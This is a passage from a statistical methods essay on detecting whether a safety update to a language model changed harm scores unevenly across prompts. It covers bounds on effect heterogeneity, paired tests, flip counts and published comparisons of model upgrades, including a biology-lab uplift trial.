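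Coarse rubrics have a similar effect. If a judge grades single responses from 0 to 3, a uniform shift must be a whole number of grades, so an average drop of 0.1 must be uneven at that level. Averaging several responses per prompt helps, but the scores still fall on a grid. With ten yes-or-no responses, old scores can be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, while new scores corrected by 0.05 fall halfway between. Under the equal shift, this mismatch alone produces a gap of about 0.28. The randomization method doesn't solve the problem. With c = −0.05, it assigns an impossible score of −0.05 under the new version to a prompt with no harmful responses.

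Ties also affect the choice of test. The expectile test assumes that no sizable group of prompts has exactly the same score near the expectiles it uses. With exact scores, the old version satisfies this assumption, because its expectiles between levels 0.1 and 0.9 run from 0.11 to 0.45 and no prompts score in that range. With ten responses per prompt, many prompts score exactly 0.2 or 0.3, so the assumption fails.

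In the randomization method, the Wasserstein distance would be less sensitive to ties. In the earlier example with 205 and 195 risky prompts, the distance is 0.01 after the imperfect correction, compared with 0.09 for the concentrated version after an exact correction. For percentiles, *Generic Inference on Quantile and Quantile Effect Functions for Discrete Outcomes* (Chernozhukov, Fernandez-Val and colleagues, 2016) constructs confidence bands that remain valid with tied scores.

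Measuring the change in log-odds removes the floor for prompts with low but positive scores. A drop of 0.46 in log-odds takes a harm probability of 0.01 to about 0.006, not below zero. But a measured score of zero has no finite log-odds, and if we add a small constant to fix this, as is usual, the result depends on the constant. If a prompt goes from one harmful response in ten to none, the log-odds fall by 1.2 if we add half a response to the harmful and harmless counts, and by 2.5 if we add a tenth. *Logs with zeros?* (2022) similarly proves that when a treatment moves outcomes to or from zero, the average effect on a scale such as log(1 + Y) depends on the units of Y. Prompts that draw no harmful responses from either version still show no change, so the floor remains for them.

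Ding and colleagues prove that if two continuous distributions never cross, some increasing transformation turns the difference between them into an exact shift. In that case, a search across scales will find one on which the change looks uniform.

Another option is to test only the prompts with room to improve. In the floor example, the 200 prompts that started at 0.60 all fell by 0.05, so a test on those prompts would correctly find no departure from a uniform shift. But it would miss any new harm in the other 800 prompts. If 100 of them rose from zero to 0.30, average harm would increase from 0.12 to 0.14, while the restricted test's result would still be consistent with a uniform improvement.

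The evaluator also has to select the prompts using responses that are not part of the test. Among 800 prompts with a true harm probability of 0.10, about 211 will produce at least two harmful responses in ten, and their average measured score will be 0.23. Ten new responses to each of those prompts from the same version would average 0.10, so the score would appear to improve by 0.13 even though the model had not changed.

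*Logs with zeros?* suggests estimating separately whether outcomes move to or from zero and how much the nonzero ones change. The bounds it uses for the second part require that outcomes cross zero in only one direction. For a safety change, that would mean assuming that no prompt went from a harmless response to a harmful one, which is one of the things the evaluator needs to find out.

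## How much could effects vary if each case was seen under only one version?

A developer who introduces a new version gradually may send half of its users to the old version and half to the new one, so each conversation happens under only one version. Results also can't be paired case by case when a developer publishes a histogram of scores for each version without identifying the prompts, or when each participant in a misuse study works under only one condition. Such data show the two marginal distributions but not the joint distribution.

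The data still rule out many joint distributions, because the true one must match both marginal distributions. Among the joint distributions that match both, any quantity of interest has a smallest and a largest possible value. Statisticians call these bounds sharp if no tighter ones follow from the same data.

### Bounds for yes-or-no outcomes

Suppose a developer assigns conversations to the two versions at random, and 20% are harmful under the old version and 15% under the new one. Kowalski (2020), in *Counting Defiers*, sorts the participants in an experiment into four types by their outcomes under both treatments. For conversations, the types are:

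- newly harmful, meaning harmful only under the new version (share a)
- newly harmless, meaning harmful only under the old version (share b)
- harmful under both (share c)
- harmful under neither

The two harm rates give two equations:

a + c = 0.15 and b + c = 0.20

These can't determine three unknowns. Subtracting one from the other gives b − a = 0.05, which is the average improvement. Since a can't be negative or exceed 0.15, between 0 and 15% of conversations could be newly harmful, and between 5% and 20% could be newly harmless. The general formulas are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds:

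max(0, p_new − p_old) ≤ a ≤ min(p_new, 1 − p_old)

max(0, p_old − p_new) ≤ b ≤ min(p_old, 1 − p_new)

At one extreme, the new version prevents harm in 5% of conversations and causes none. At the other, it prevents all the old version's harm and causes new harm in 15% of conversations. Collecting more conversations would measure the two versions' harm rates more precisely but would not narrow the range between these extremes. Part of the range reflects chance in individual responses, since even comparing two copies of the old version would give bounds of 0 to 20% for both harm prevented and harm caused.

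In *Assessing the Treatment Effect Heterogeneity with a Latent Variable*, Yin, Liu and Geng (2016) call the shares of patients helped and harmed by a treatment the treatment benefit rate and the treatment harm rate. They note that even a randomized trial can't determine these rates without further assumptions. Kowalski points out that the lower bound on the share made worse is zero whenever the average improves, so these bounds can't show that a version with a lower harm rate made any conversation worse.

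### Can a small experiment tell us more?

Kowalski argues that a randomized experiment contains information that these bounds ignore. *Starting Small* (Christy and Kowalski, 2024) illustrates this with an experiment in which one of two people is randomly given the treatment and both survive. If both would have survived either way, this result was certain. If the treatment would have changed the outcome for either of them, the opposite assignment would have caused at least one death, so the result had a probability of one half. The data therefore favor the first explanation by a factor of two.

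Kowalski applies this reasoning to two hypothetical drug trials with 100 participants each. In both, the usual estimate is that the drug would save 40 more people than it would kill. The method gives 95% confidence that the drug would kill at least three people in one trial, but no evidence that it would kill anyone in the other. In a real trial of vitamin C for 28 patients with sepsis, Christy and Kowalski find that the most likely explanation of the data is that the treatment helped 21 patients and was unsafe for the other 7. They suggest that this could explain the mixed results of ten later trials.

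That conclusion is weak, because trials can disagree for many other reasons, and the most likely of several thousand possible splits may still be improbable. The method's conclusions also apply only to the people in the experiment. If they are random draws from a much larger population, the data depend only on the two outcome rates, and the extra information disappears. A developer who wants to know about future conversations therefore has only the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

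### Bounds on the effect variance

For graded scores, we can bound the effect variance V. The variance of a difference between two scores is

V = σ²_old + σ²_new − 2ρ σ_old σ_new

where σ_old and σ_new are the standard deviations under each version, and ρ is the correlation between a prompt's old and new scores. Without paired data, ρ is unknown, but it must lie between −1 and 1. Putting in these two values gives

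(σ_new − σ_old)² ≤ V ≤ (σ_new + σ_old)²

*On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio* (Volkmann, 2020) derives the equivalent bounds for drug trials. In the equal-shift case, both standard deviations are 0.20, so V could be anywhere from 0 to 0.16.

These bounds can be calculated from published standard deviations alone, but they are often wider than necessary. A correlation of −1 is possible only if the two distributions have mirror-image shapes. Harm scores usually have many low values and a few high ones under both versions, so their distributions can't be mirror images.

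Ding and colleagues give sharp bounds that use the full distributions. To find the lower bound, match old and new scores of the same rank, as in the earlier comparison of percentiles. To find the upper bound, match the highest old score with the lowest new one, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. The variance of the differences in each matching is the bound. In symbols, with Q(u) for the score below which a share u of the prompts fall and τ̄ for the average effect,

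lower bound = ∫ [Q_new(u) − Q_old(u)]² du − τ̄²

upper bound = ∫ [Q_new(u) − Q_old(1 − u)]² du − τ̄²

In the equal-shift case, matching in opposite order pairs the 200 old scores of 0.60 with new scores of 0.05, and 200 old scores of 0.10 with new scores of 0.55. The remaining 600 cases go from 0.10 to 0.05. This matching is the swapped version, so the sharp upper bound on the effect variance is 0.10. The correlation between old and new scores in this matching is only −0.25, the lowest these two distributions allow.

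| New version | Simple bounds on V | Sharp bounds on V | True V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shift | 0 to 0.16 | 0 to 0.10 | 0 |
| Concentrated | 0.0025 to 0.1225 | 0.0225 to 0.0725 | 0.0225 |
| Mixed | 0.012 to 0.085 | 0.0185 to 0.0585 | 0.0385 |
| Swapped | 0 to 0.16 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.10 |

For the concentrated and mixed versions, the sharp lower bound is clearly above zero, so two histograms are enough to establish that the effect varied by at least that amount. For the other two versions, the histograms are compatible with both a uniform shift and effects as uneven as those of the swapped version.

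Ding and colleagues also offer a way to explore the values in between. Suppose that a share r of the prompts keep their rank, while the rest receive new scores unrelated to their old ones. Then

V = r × lower bound + (1 − r) × (σ²_old + σ²_new)

If 90% of prompts keep their rank in the equal-shift case, V is 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008. Its square root is about 0.09, almost twice the average effect, so even modest reshuffling would make the effects very uneven. The data contain no information about r, so an evaluator should report V for a range of plausible values of r.

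All these bounds assume that the histograms show the prompts' true scores. If each score comes from only a few responses, sampling noise raises the upper bound and can push the lower bound above the true effect variance. With a single yes-or-no response per prompt, the lower bound in the equal-shift case would be 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, although the true effect variance is zero.

### How many prompts became more dangerous?

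The effect variance doesn't separate improvements from new harm, so an evaluator may prefer to bound the share of prompts whose score rose, or rose by more than some threshold t. In the mixed case, 80% of prompts score 0.10 or less under the old version and 70% do under the new one. So the scores of at least 10% of prompts must have risen from 0.10 or below to above 0.10, however the old and new scores are paired.

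The Makarov bounds extend this argument to every score y and any threshold:

share with τ > t ≥ max over y of [F_old(y − t) − F_new(y)]

share with τ > t ≤ 1 − max over y of [F_new(y) − F*_old(y − t)]

F(x) is again the share of prompts that score x or less, while F*(x) is the share that score less than x. If either maximum is negative, zero takes its place. Zhang and Richardson (2024) trace the underlying problem to Kolmogorov in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*. They report that Makarov and Rüschendorf solved it independently in 1982, and that Fan and Park brought the bounds into causal inference in 2010.

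With t = 0, the bounds for the four-case example are:

| New version | Became more dangerous | True share | Became safer | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shift | 0 to 20% | 0 | 80% to 100% | 100% |
| Concentrated | 0 to 10% | 0 | 10% to 20% | 10% |
| Mixed | 10% to 30% | 10% | exactly 20% | 20% |
| Swapped | 0 to 20% | 20% | 80% to 100% | 80% |

The mixed version is the only one for which two histograms prove that some prompts got worse. The Wasserstein distance led to the same conclusion, but the Makarov bounds also give a minimum for the share of prompts that got worse. For the equal shift, the histograms can't rule out that 20% of prompts became more dangerous by more than 0.40.

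Zhang and Richardson stress that each bound holds for one threshold at a time. In general, no single joint distribution reaches the bound at every threshold, so a curve drawn through the bounds is not a possible distribution of effects.

Zhang and Richardson also correct a mistake that matters for safety scores. The usual statement of the bounds, for example in *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022), has F_old where the second formula above has F*_old. This makes no difference for continuous scores, but the usual version isn't sharp for discrete ones. In the yes-or-no example with harm rates of 20% and 15%, the usual version would allow up to 95% of conversations to be newly harmful, while the sharp limit is 15%. Anyone who runs existing software on harm labels or a four-point severity scale should check which version it uses.

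Real data can leave a wide range even after adjustments. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) estimates that between 28% and 96% of borrowers benefited from the payment plan it studied.

Estimating these bounds from samples also biases them, because each bound uses the largest gap between two distributions, and chance tends to widen that gap. If we compare two separate samples of 1,000 finely graded scores from the same version, the largest gap in one direction will average about 0.03. That would suggest that at least 3% of cases became more dangerous, even though nothing had changed. An evaluator has to correct for this bias and add a confidence interval.

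### What happened to the riskiest prompts?

Kaji and Cao (2025), in *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, derive bounds on the effects for cases within a chosen range of the old version's distribution. An evaluator can therefore study the riskiest fifth of the prompts without assuming that prompts keep their ranks.

In the example, the 200 riskiest prompts have an average old score of 0.60. Their average new score can't be higher than the average of the 200 highest new scores, or lower than the average of the 200 lowest. For the concentrated version, these averages are 0.35 and 0.10, so harm on the riskiest prompts fell by between 0.25 and 0.50. For the mixed version, it fell by between 0.30 and 0.50. For both the equal shift and the swapped version, the range is 0.05 to 0.55. The actual drop was 0.05 for the equal shift and 0.55 for the swapped version.

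The improvement on the riskiest prompts is smallest if every prompt keeps its rank. Comparing the top fifth of each histogram therefore gives a cautious estimate of how much the old problem cases improved, but it doesn't show whether other prompts became problem cases.

Kaji and Cao also bound the shares of winners and losers within a range. These bounds hold for both continuous and discrete scores, and they reduce to the Makarov bounds if the range covers everyone. In the mixed case, between 12.5% and 37.5% of the 800 safer prompts became more dangerous.

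Bounds can be informative even when the average effect is uncertain. Kaji and Cao reanalyzed an experiment with small loans in rural Ethiopia. The average effect on the value of a household's livestock was 227 birr, with a 95% confidence interval from −12 to 470. But the lower bound on the average effect was significantly positive for the poorest 27% of households, and for almost every larger group formed by adding the next-poorest households. They attribute the uncertainty in the overall average mostly to a few households with very valuable herds. Harm scores may behave similarly if a few extreme prompts dominate the average.

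### How recorded features tighten the bounds

The bounds get tighter if the evaluator knows something about each case that helps predict its score, such as its topic or an earlier model's score on it. The evaluator calculates the bounds within each group of similar cases and averages them, weighting each group by its size. *Partial Identification and Inference for Conditional Distributions of Treatment Effects* (2021) notes that the bounds may also be narrower for a subgroup than for the whole population.

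Return to live traffic with one yes-or-no outcome per conversation, and suppose that the requests match the four-case example. Without further information, the share of newly harmful conversations is between 0 and 15% for all four versions. If the developer records features that separate the types of request, the bounds become:

| New version | Newly harmful, no features | Newly harmful, request type known |
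|---|---|---|
| Equal shift | 0 to 15% | 0 to 12% |
| Concentrated | 0 to 15% | 0 to 13% |
| Mixed | 0 to 15% | 3% to 15% |
| Swapped | 0 to 15% | 9% to 15% |

The most useful change is in the lower bounds. In the swapped case, 20% of requests are of a type whose harm rate rose from 0.10 to 0.55, so at least 0.20 × 0.45 = 9% of all conversations became harmful. The remaining gap between the lower and upper bounds comes from chance in individual responses, so more detail about the requests would not remove it.

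Ding and colleagues split each effect into a systematic part, which the recorded features predict, and an idiosyncratic remainder. The variances of the two parts add up to the effect variance, V. An evaluator can estimate the systematic variance directly, so only the idiosyncratic variance needs bounds.

Suppose a classifier has flagged the 200 risky prompts, and the evaluator has separate histograms for flagged and unflagged prompts. In the swapped case, average harm fell by 0.55 on flagged prompts and rose by 0.075 on the others, which gives a systematic variance of 0.0625. Since all the unflagged prompts had the same old score, we can calculate the idiosyncratic variance exactly, and it is 0.0375. The two add up to 0.10, the true variance of the effects. In the equal-shift case, the same calculation gives zero. With a single good predictor of the old scores, the evaluator can therefore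 distinguish two cases that looked identical without it.

Features that don't predict the scores, such as topics that all contain the same mix of risky and safe prompts, leave the bounds as wide as before. An evaluator who plans to split traffic should decide beforehand which predictors of harm to record.

### What if no case got worse?

Researchers often get exact answers by assuming monotonicity, which here means that the new version makes no case more harmful. Under that assumption, if the harm rate falls from 20% to 15%, no conversations become harmful and exactly 5% of all conversations become harmless.

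The assumption is just as powerful for graded scores. In the equal-shift histograms, the 800 prompts that scored 0.10 must now score 0.05, because the only other new score, 0.55, is higher than 0.10. The 200 risky prompts must then score 0.55, so every prompt fell by 0.05 and V is zero.

But the swapped version has the same histograms, so an evaluator who assumed monotonicity would conclude that it also lowered harm equally on every prompt. They would miss the 200 prompts that became more dangerous, and the histograms wouldn't reveal the error. Histograms can sometimes show that monotonicity is false, as they do for the mixed version, but they can't confirm it.

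Whether monotonicity is reasonable depends on how the change works. A filter that only replaces some of the model's responses with refusals can hardly make a single response more harmful, though a blocked user might rephrase the request and get a more harmful answer later in the conversation. Retraining changes the model's responses to all kinds of requests and could make some of them more harmful. For most safety training, monotonicity rules out that possibility by assumption.

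If we instead assume that the outcomes under the two versions are independent, the same data imply that 0.80 × 0.15 = 12% of conversations would be newly harmful. Some researchers assume independence only among cases with the same recorded features. Yin and colleagues consider even this too strict and also allow for one unrecorded trait that influences both outcomes. Their method gives exact rates, but only if the trait and the outcomes follow a particular statistical model.

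An assumption about some cases can also reveal harm to others. Kaji and Cao reanalyzed Connecticut's Jobs First welfare reform and found that, among participants in the bottom 55% of earnings under the old program, at least 13% earned more under the new one. Without further assumptions, they could not show that anyone earned less. They then assumed, based on economic theory, that anyone who would not work under the new program would not work under the old one either. Under this assumption, at least 12% of participants in roughly the top 14% of earnings earned less because of the reform.

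### A trial of language-model help in a biology laboratory

In misuse studies, each participant usually works under one condition, because someone who has learned a task can't attempt it again as a beginner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

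This trial compares access to language models with no access, so it provides no evidence about a safety change between two versions of a model. A trial comparing versions would assign some participants to the old model and others to the new one, and the same bounds would apply.

Of the 77 participants with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without them. Under the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, the share of participants who would succeed only with a language model could be anywhere from 0 to 5.2%, and the share who would succeed only without one could be from 1.4% to 6.6%. At the upper limits, nobody would succeed under both conditions. The bounds are narrow in percentage points because success was rare, but they give little information about whether the same people would succeed either way.

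These figures treat the observed rates as exact, but with so few successes the rates are very imprecise. A 95% confidence interval for the success rate with language models extends to about 13%, so the share of people who would succeed only with a model could also be that high. The lower bound of 1.4% for people who would succeed only without a model comes from a difference of one success and is indistinguishable from zero. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting much higher success rates, and they estimate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

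Success rates were higher for cell culture, one of the three core tasks, at 68.8% with language models and 55.3% without. The bounds are wide even before allowing for sampling error. Between 14% and 45% of participants would succeed only with a language model, and between 0 and 31% only without one. Hong and colleagues tested whether the effect on this task depended on traits such as nonverbal reasoning or earlier experience with biology, and found no clear differences. That result is compatible with a similar effect on everyone, but also with language models causing almost half of the participants to succeed and almost a third to fail.

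## What does running both versions on the same prompts add?

A language model, unlike a patient, can answer the same prompt under both versions any number of times. An evaluator can therefore match each prompt's new score to its old one and, with enough responses, estimate the effect on every prompt. The two histograms alone only show that the effect variance of the equal shift is between 0 and 0.10.

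It helps to alternate between the versions during the test. If an evaluator collects all the old version's responses in one week and all the new version's in the next, any change in the service or the judge between those weeks will look like an effect of the new version.

### Paired tests of the average

Miller recommends basing the standard error of a comparison on the differences between paired scores. If dᵢ is the new version's measured score minus the old version's on prompt i, and there are N prompts, then

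paired standard error = √(Var(d) / N)

The unpaired standard error adds the variances of the two versions' scores without accounting for how the scores are related. The squared paired standard error is smaller than the squared unpaired one by 2 Cov(old, new)/N, where Cov(old, new) is the covariance of the true scores. Miller expects this covariance to be positive for most pairs of models, because models tend to score poorly on the same questions.

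With ten responses per prompt, pairing reduces the standard error from 0.0100 to 0.0046 in the equal-shift case. In the swapped case, the correct standard error is the paired one, 0.0110, which is slightly larger than the unpaired 0.0100 because prompts that score high under the old version tend to score low under the new one.

This formula treats the prompts as a random sample from a larger population, so the average is less certain when the effect varies between prompts. In the concentrated case, the paired standard error is 0.0067, but it would be 0.0047 if the evaluator cared only about these 1,000 prompts. The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, which ten rewordings of one request are not. Miller gives a version that accounts for such clusters. On a reading test with many questions per passage, ignoring the clusters made the standard error of a single model's score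 a third of the correct size.

If each version gives only one yes-or-no response per prompt, the usual paired test is McNemar's. Let b be the number of prompts that went from harmless to harmful, and c the number that went from harmful to harmless. The test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A McNemar statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Prompts with the same result under both versions don't affect the statistic. Since b − c is N times the change in the average, McNemar's test and the paired standard error both concern the average effect, and neither tests whether the effect was the same on every prompt.

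### Why single flips mislead

McNemar's test uses only the totals b and c, but an evaluator may be tempted to read the individual flips as a list of prompts that got better or worse. In the four-case example, with one independent response per version, the expected numbers are:

| Comparison with the old version | Harmless to harmful | Harmful to harmless | McNemar's χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 120 | 120 | 0 |
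| Equal shift | 80 | 130 | 11.9 |
| Concentrated | 100 | 150 | 10.0 |
| Mixed | 115 | 165 | 8.9 |
| Swapped | 130 | 180 | 8.1 |

Under the equal shift, 80 prompts go from harmless to harmful even though every prompt became safer. An identical copy of the old version would produce 120 such flips, more than the mixed version, which made 100 prompts more dangerous. The number of flips is therefore a poor measure of how many prompts got worse.

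Software engineers call a change from a right answer to a wrong one a negative flip. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) retrained text classifiers, changing only the random seed. On four tasks, 2.3% to 4.2% of test items flipped from right to wrong, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found more flips when they retrained Llama 1 and Llama 2 for the same task and replaced the first with the second. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, accuracy rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of the questions flipped from right to wrong.

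Published rates also use different denominators. Xie and Echterhoff divide by all items. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the items that the old model got right, which would make the HellaSwag rate about 14%.

Sheng and Lu label each flip from a single answer per version at temperature 0. They describe this setting as deterministic, but in practice it often isn't, as Larsen found for refusals. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that rerunning the same models and prompts at temperature 0 changed 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts. The changes in the two directions nearly canceled, so the averages hid most of them.

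### Estimating the effect variance

The measured differences between paired scores vary because the effects differ and because of sampling noise:

Var(d) = V + (W_old + W_new) / K

V is the effect variance, K the number of responses per prompt, and W_old and W_new the two versions' average within-prompt variances. With at least two responses per prompt from each version, the evaluator can estimate the noise and subtract it, as for a single version's scores, which leaves an estimate of V. With ten responses per prompt, the four cases look like this:

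| New version | Variance of measured differences | Sampling noise | Effect variance (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shift | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0 |
| Concentrated | 0.045 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Mixed | 0.062 | 0.024 | 0.0385 |
| Swapped | 0.121 | 0.021 | 0.10 |

In the equal-shift case, all of the observed variance is noise. An evaluator who forgot to subtract the noise would conclude that effects typically differ from the average by 0.14, almost three times the average effect. In the concentrated case, half of the observed variance is noise. The swapped version can now be clearly distinguished from the equal shift, even though the two had the same histogram.

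Miller's formula for planning an evaluation also separates the effect variance, which he writes as ω², from the noise. But he estimates ω² directly from the measured scores, which is accurate only if each prompt has many responses.

The subtraction doesn't remove consistent judging errors. If the judge overlooks the new version's harmful responses only on certain topics, those errors count toward V.

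### Testing for unequal effects

An estimate of V above zero may still be due to chance. In the equal-shift case, with 1,000 prompts and ten responses each, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.001, and the estimate will be slightly negative about half the time. To find out how large an estimate chance could produce, the evaluator can simulate a world in which the shift is uniform, a method called a parametric bootstrap:

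1. Calculate the average effect τ̄ from the real data.
2. For each prompt, estimate the old score on the assumption that the effect was exactly τ̄. A simple estimate is the average of the measured old score and the measured new score minus τ̄.
3. Simulate K responses from the old version using this score, and K from the new version using this score plus τ̄.
4. Estimate the effect variance from the simulated responses, subtracting the noise in the same way as before.
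5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of simulations in which the estimate is at least as large as the real one.

The concentrated version's estimate of 0.0225 would be far outside the range of the simulated values. Ten responses per prompt are too few to measure any one prompt well, but 1,000 prompts together provide plenty of evidence about how much the effects vary.

Step 2 is the weak point because it can produce impossible scores. In the equal-shift case, about a fifth of the safer prompts would get no harmful responses from either version, and their estimated new score would be −0.025. Setting such scores to zero makes the simulated effects slightly uneven. This hardly matters here, but it could when most prompts score close to zero.

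A mixed model estimates the same quantity by regression. "Mixed" means that some terms are fixed numbers, such as the average effect, while others vary randomly between prompts:

score = μ + τ̄ × version + aᵢ + bᵢ × version + noise

Here version is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one, μ is the old version's average score, aᵢ is how far prompt i's old score is from that average, and bᵢ is how far its effect is from the average effect. The variance of bᵢ is V. The important term is bᵢ, the version-by-prompt term, which many mixed models leave out. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits a model with a term for each question but no version-by-question term. With two models, it gives the same result as Miller's paired test, and any variation in the effect across questions becomes part of the noise. To separate that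 variation from the noise, the evaluator needs both the extra term and repeated responses.

The main advantage of a mixed model is that it can handle unequal numbers of responses, several judges, and groups of related prompts, but it can also go wrong in more ways. When Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 questions, the first attempt included a term for each subject but none for each question. Adding the question term reduced the standard error from 0.0157 to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from paired tests. In simulations with yes-or-no scores, the software sometimes estimated a variance as exactly zero even though the data contained clusters, so an estimate of zero for V doesn't prove that the shift was uniform.

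Mixed models for yes-or-no responses usually work in log-odds, where an effect that is uniform in probability may not be uniform. The equal shift of 0.05 in probability lowers the log-odds by 0.20 on the risky prompts and by 0.75 on the others, so such a model would correctly estimate an effect that varies in log-odds. These models also usually assume that the bᵢ follow a normal distribution, which poorly describes a repair that fixed 100 prompts and left 900 unchanged.

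### Controlling false discoveries

The evaluator can test each prompt separately to find which ones got worse, which the effect variance doesn't show. Fisher's exact test compares two counts, such as 30 harmful responses out of 50 from one version and 15 out of 50 from the other. It gives the probability of a difference at least that unlikely if both versions had the same score on that prompt.

Testing many prompts separately can produce many false alarms. If nothing changed and each of 1,000 tests has a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 50 prompts will appear to have changed. Flagging only prompts with a p-value below 0.05/1,000 would prevent almost all false alarms but miss many real changes. The usual compromise is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged prompts that are false alarms.

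The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and finding the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank/1,000. It flags the prompt with that p-value and all those ranked before it. The cutoff for the 100th smallest p-value, for example, is 0.005. If the procedure flags 100 prompts, on average no more than about five should be false alarms.

This rate doesn't measure how many changes the procedure missed. In a safety evaluation, missing a prompt that became dangerous can be much worse than checking one that didn't, so it can make sense to allow a higher rate, such as 20%, and rerun the flagged prompts.

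### Three GPT upgrades

The most detailed published comparison of this kind measures capability. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 items, 50 times each. The items came from SuperGPQA (500 questions on graduate-level knowledge), Omni-MATH hard (100 olympiad problems) and IFBench (300 tests of following instructions exactly).

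They classified an item as reliably changed if Fisher's test was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and the measured accuracy had moved by at least 20 percentage points:

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
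| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All nine comparisons include items that improved and items that got worse. A uniform shift can't move items in both directions, so this is strong evidence that none of the upgrades was uniform. The exact shares are less general, because Xu and Wu chose tests with enough items that the models got sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and rejected several well-known tests that had too few.

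To check for false alarms, Xu and Wu pooled the 100 responses to each item, randomly divided them between the two versions, and repeated the whole classification 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of the share of changed items was 0.0% in every comparison. This doesn't justify their conclusion that every item they classified as changed was above the noise floor. If no item changed, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags nothing at least 95% of the time, so the 95th percentile should be zero by design. When many items did change, the procedure is more lenient and produces some false alarms. Across the nine comparisons there were 457 reliable changes, and the procedure would allow up to about 23 of them to be false on average. The true number is probably lower, since Fisher's test is conservative and small changes don't count, but the main result would stand even with 23 false alarms.

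Over two weeks, Xu and Wu collected all the responses from one model before starting the next, so a temporary problem with the service could look like a difference between models. A check for time effects would have been more useful than random relabeling, which can't detect such a problem.

Single responses also identified the changed items poorly. Xu and Wu randomly drew one response per item from each model and compared the flips with the results from all 50. Only 87 of the 202 reliable declines appeared as flips from right to wrong. There were 175 such flips in total, so about half were reliable declines. Another 26 came from items whose accuracy was practically the same under both versions, and 8 from items that had reliably improved.

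The measured change also depended on the scoring rule. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average on IFBench fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points when the scorer ignored small formatting errors. Safety judges can create a similar discrepancy, for instance if one fails a harmless answer for omitting a warning.

The threshold of 20 points would often be too high for harm scores. Under the equal shift, this method would detect almost no reliable changes, even though the average clearly fell. It would also miss a prompt whose harm probability rose from zero to 0.10. Fifty responses would typically include five harmful ones, and that increase wouldn't be significant under Fisher's test even without the correction (p = 0.056).

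### No change and equal change are different hypotheses

Xu and Wu's relabeling simulates the case where no item changed, so it can't test whether all items changed by the same amount. Their evidence against a uniform shift is that some items moved in opposite directions.

Suppose instead that every prompt's harm probability fell from 0.60 to 0.30. With 50 responses per version, this method would classify roughly three-quarters of the prompts as reliably improved and most of the rest as inconclusive. The improvement would seem to have missed about a quarter of the prompts, when only chance determined which measured changes passed the threshold. To test whether the effect differs between prompts, the evaluator needs to compare the results with a simulation in which every prompt changes by the same amount, like the parametric bootstrap described earlier.

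### The reliable change index

Cacioli used a method from clinical psychology, where researchers want to know whether an individual patient improved by more than the measurement error. The reliable change index divides each item's change by a standard error:

index = (new score − old score) / S

Values beyond ±1.96 count as reliable. To calculate S, Cacioli split each item's ten responses into halves and measured how closely the two halves' scores matched. S is smaller when the match is closer.

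The study compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen 2.5 7B with Qwen 3 8B, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 points for Qwen. Llama reliably improved on 11.0% of all questions and reliably got worse on 10.3%, compared with 15.3% and 12.7% for Qwen. Cacioli also reported results that exclude questions both versions always got right or always got wrong.

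The Llama counts are inconsistent. The percentages for the full test work out to 426 changed items, but those for the 952 remaining items work out to 591 (321 improvements and 270 declines), and a subset can't contain more changed items than the full test. The Qwen counts are consistent, at 560 in both.

A more basic problem is that S is the same for every item, although some items are much noisier than others. For Llama, S was 0.085, so a change of 0.2 counted as reliable. But if both versions have a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, the difference in accuracy between two sets of ten responses has a standard error of 0.22. Such an item would count as "reliably changed" about half the time, rather than 5%. S is too small for these items because it mostly reflects the many items that the models always got right or always got wrong. Cacioli acknowledges that the noise differs between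 items and suggests a hierarchical model.

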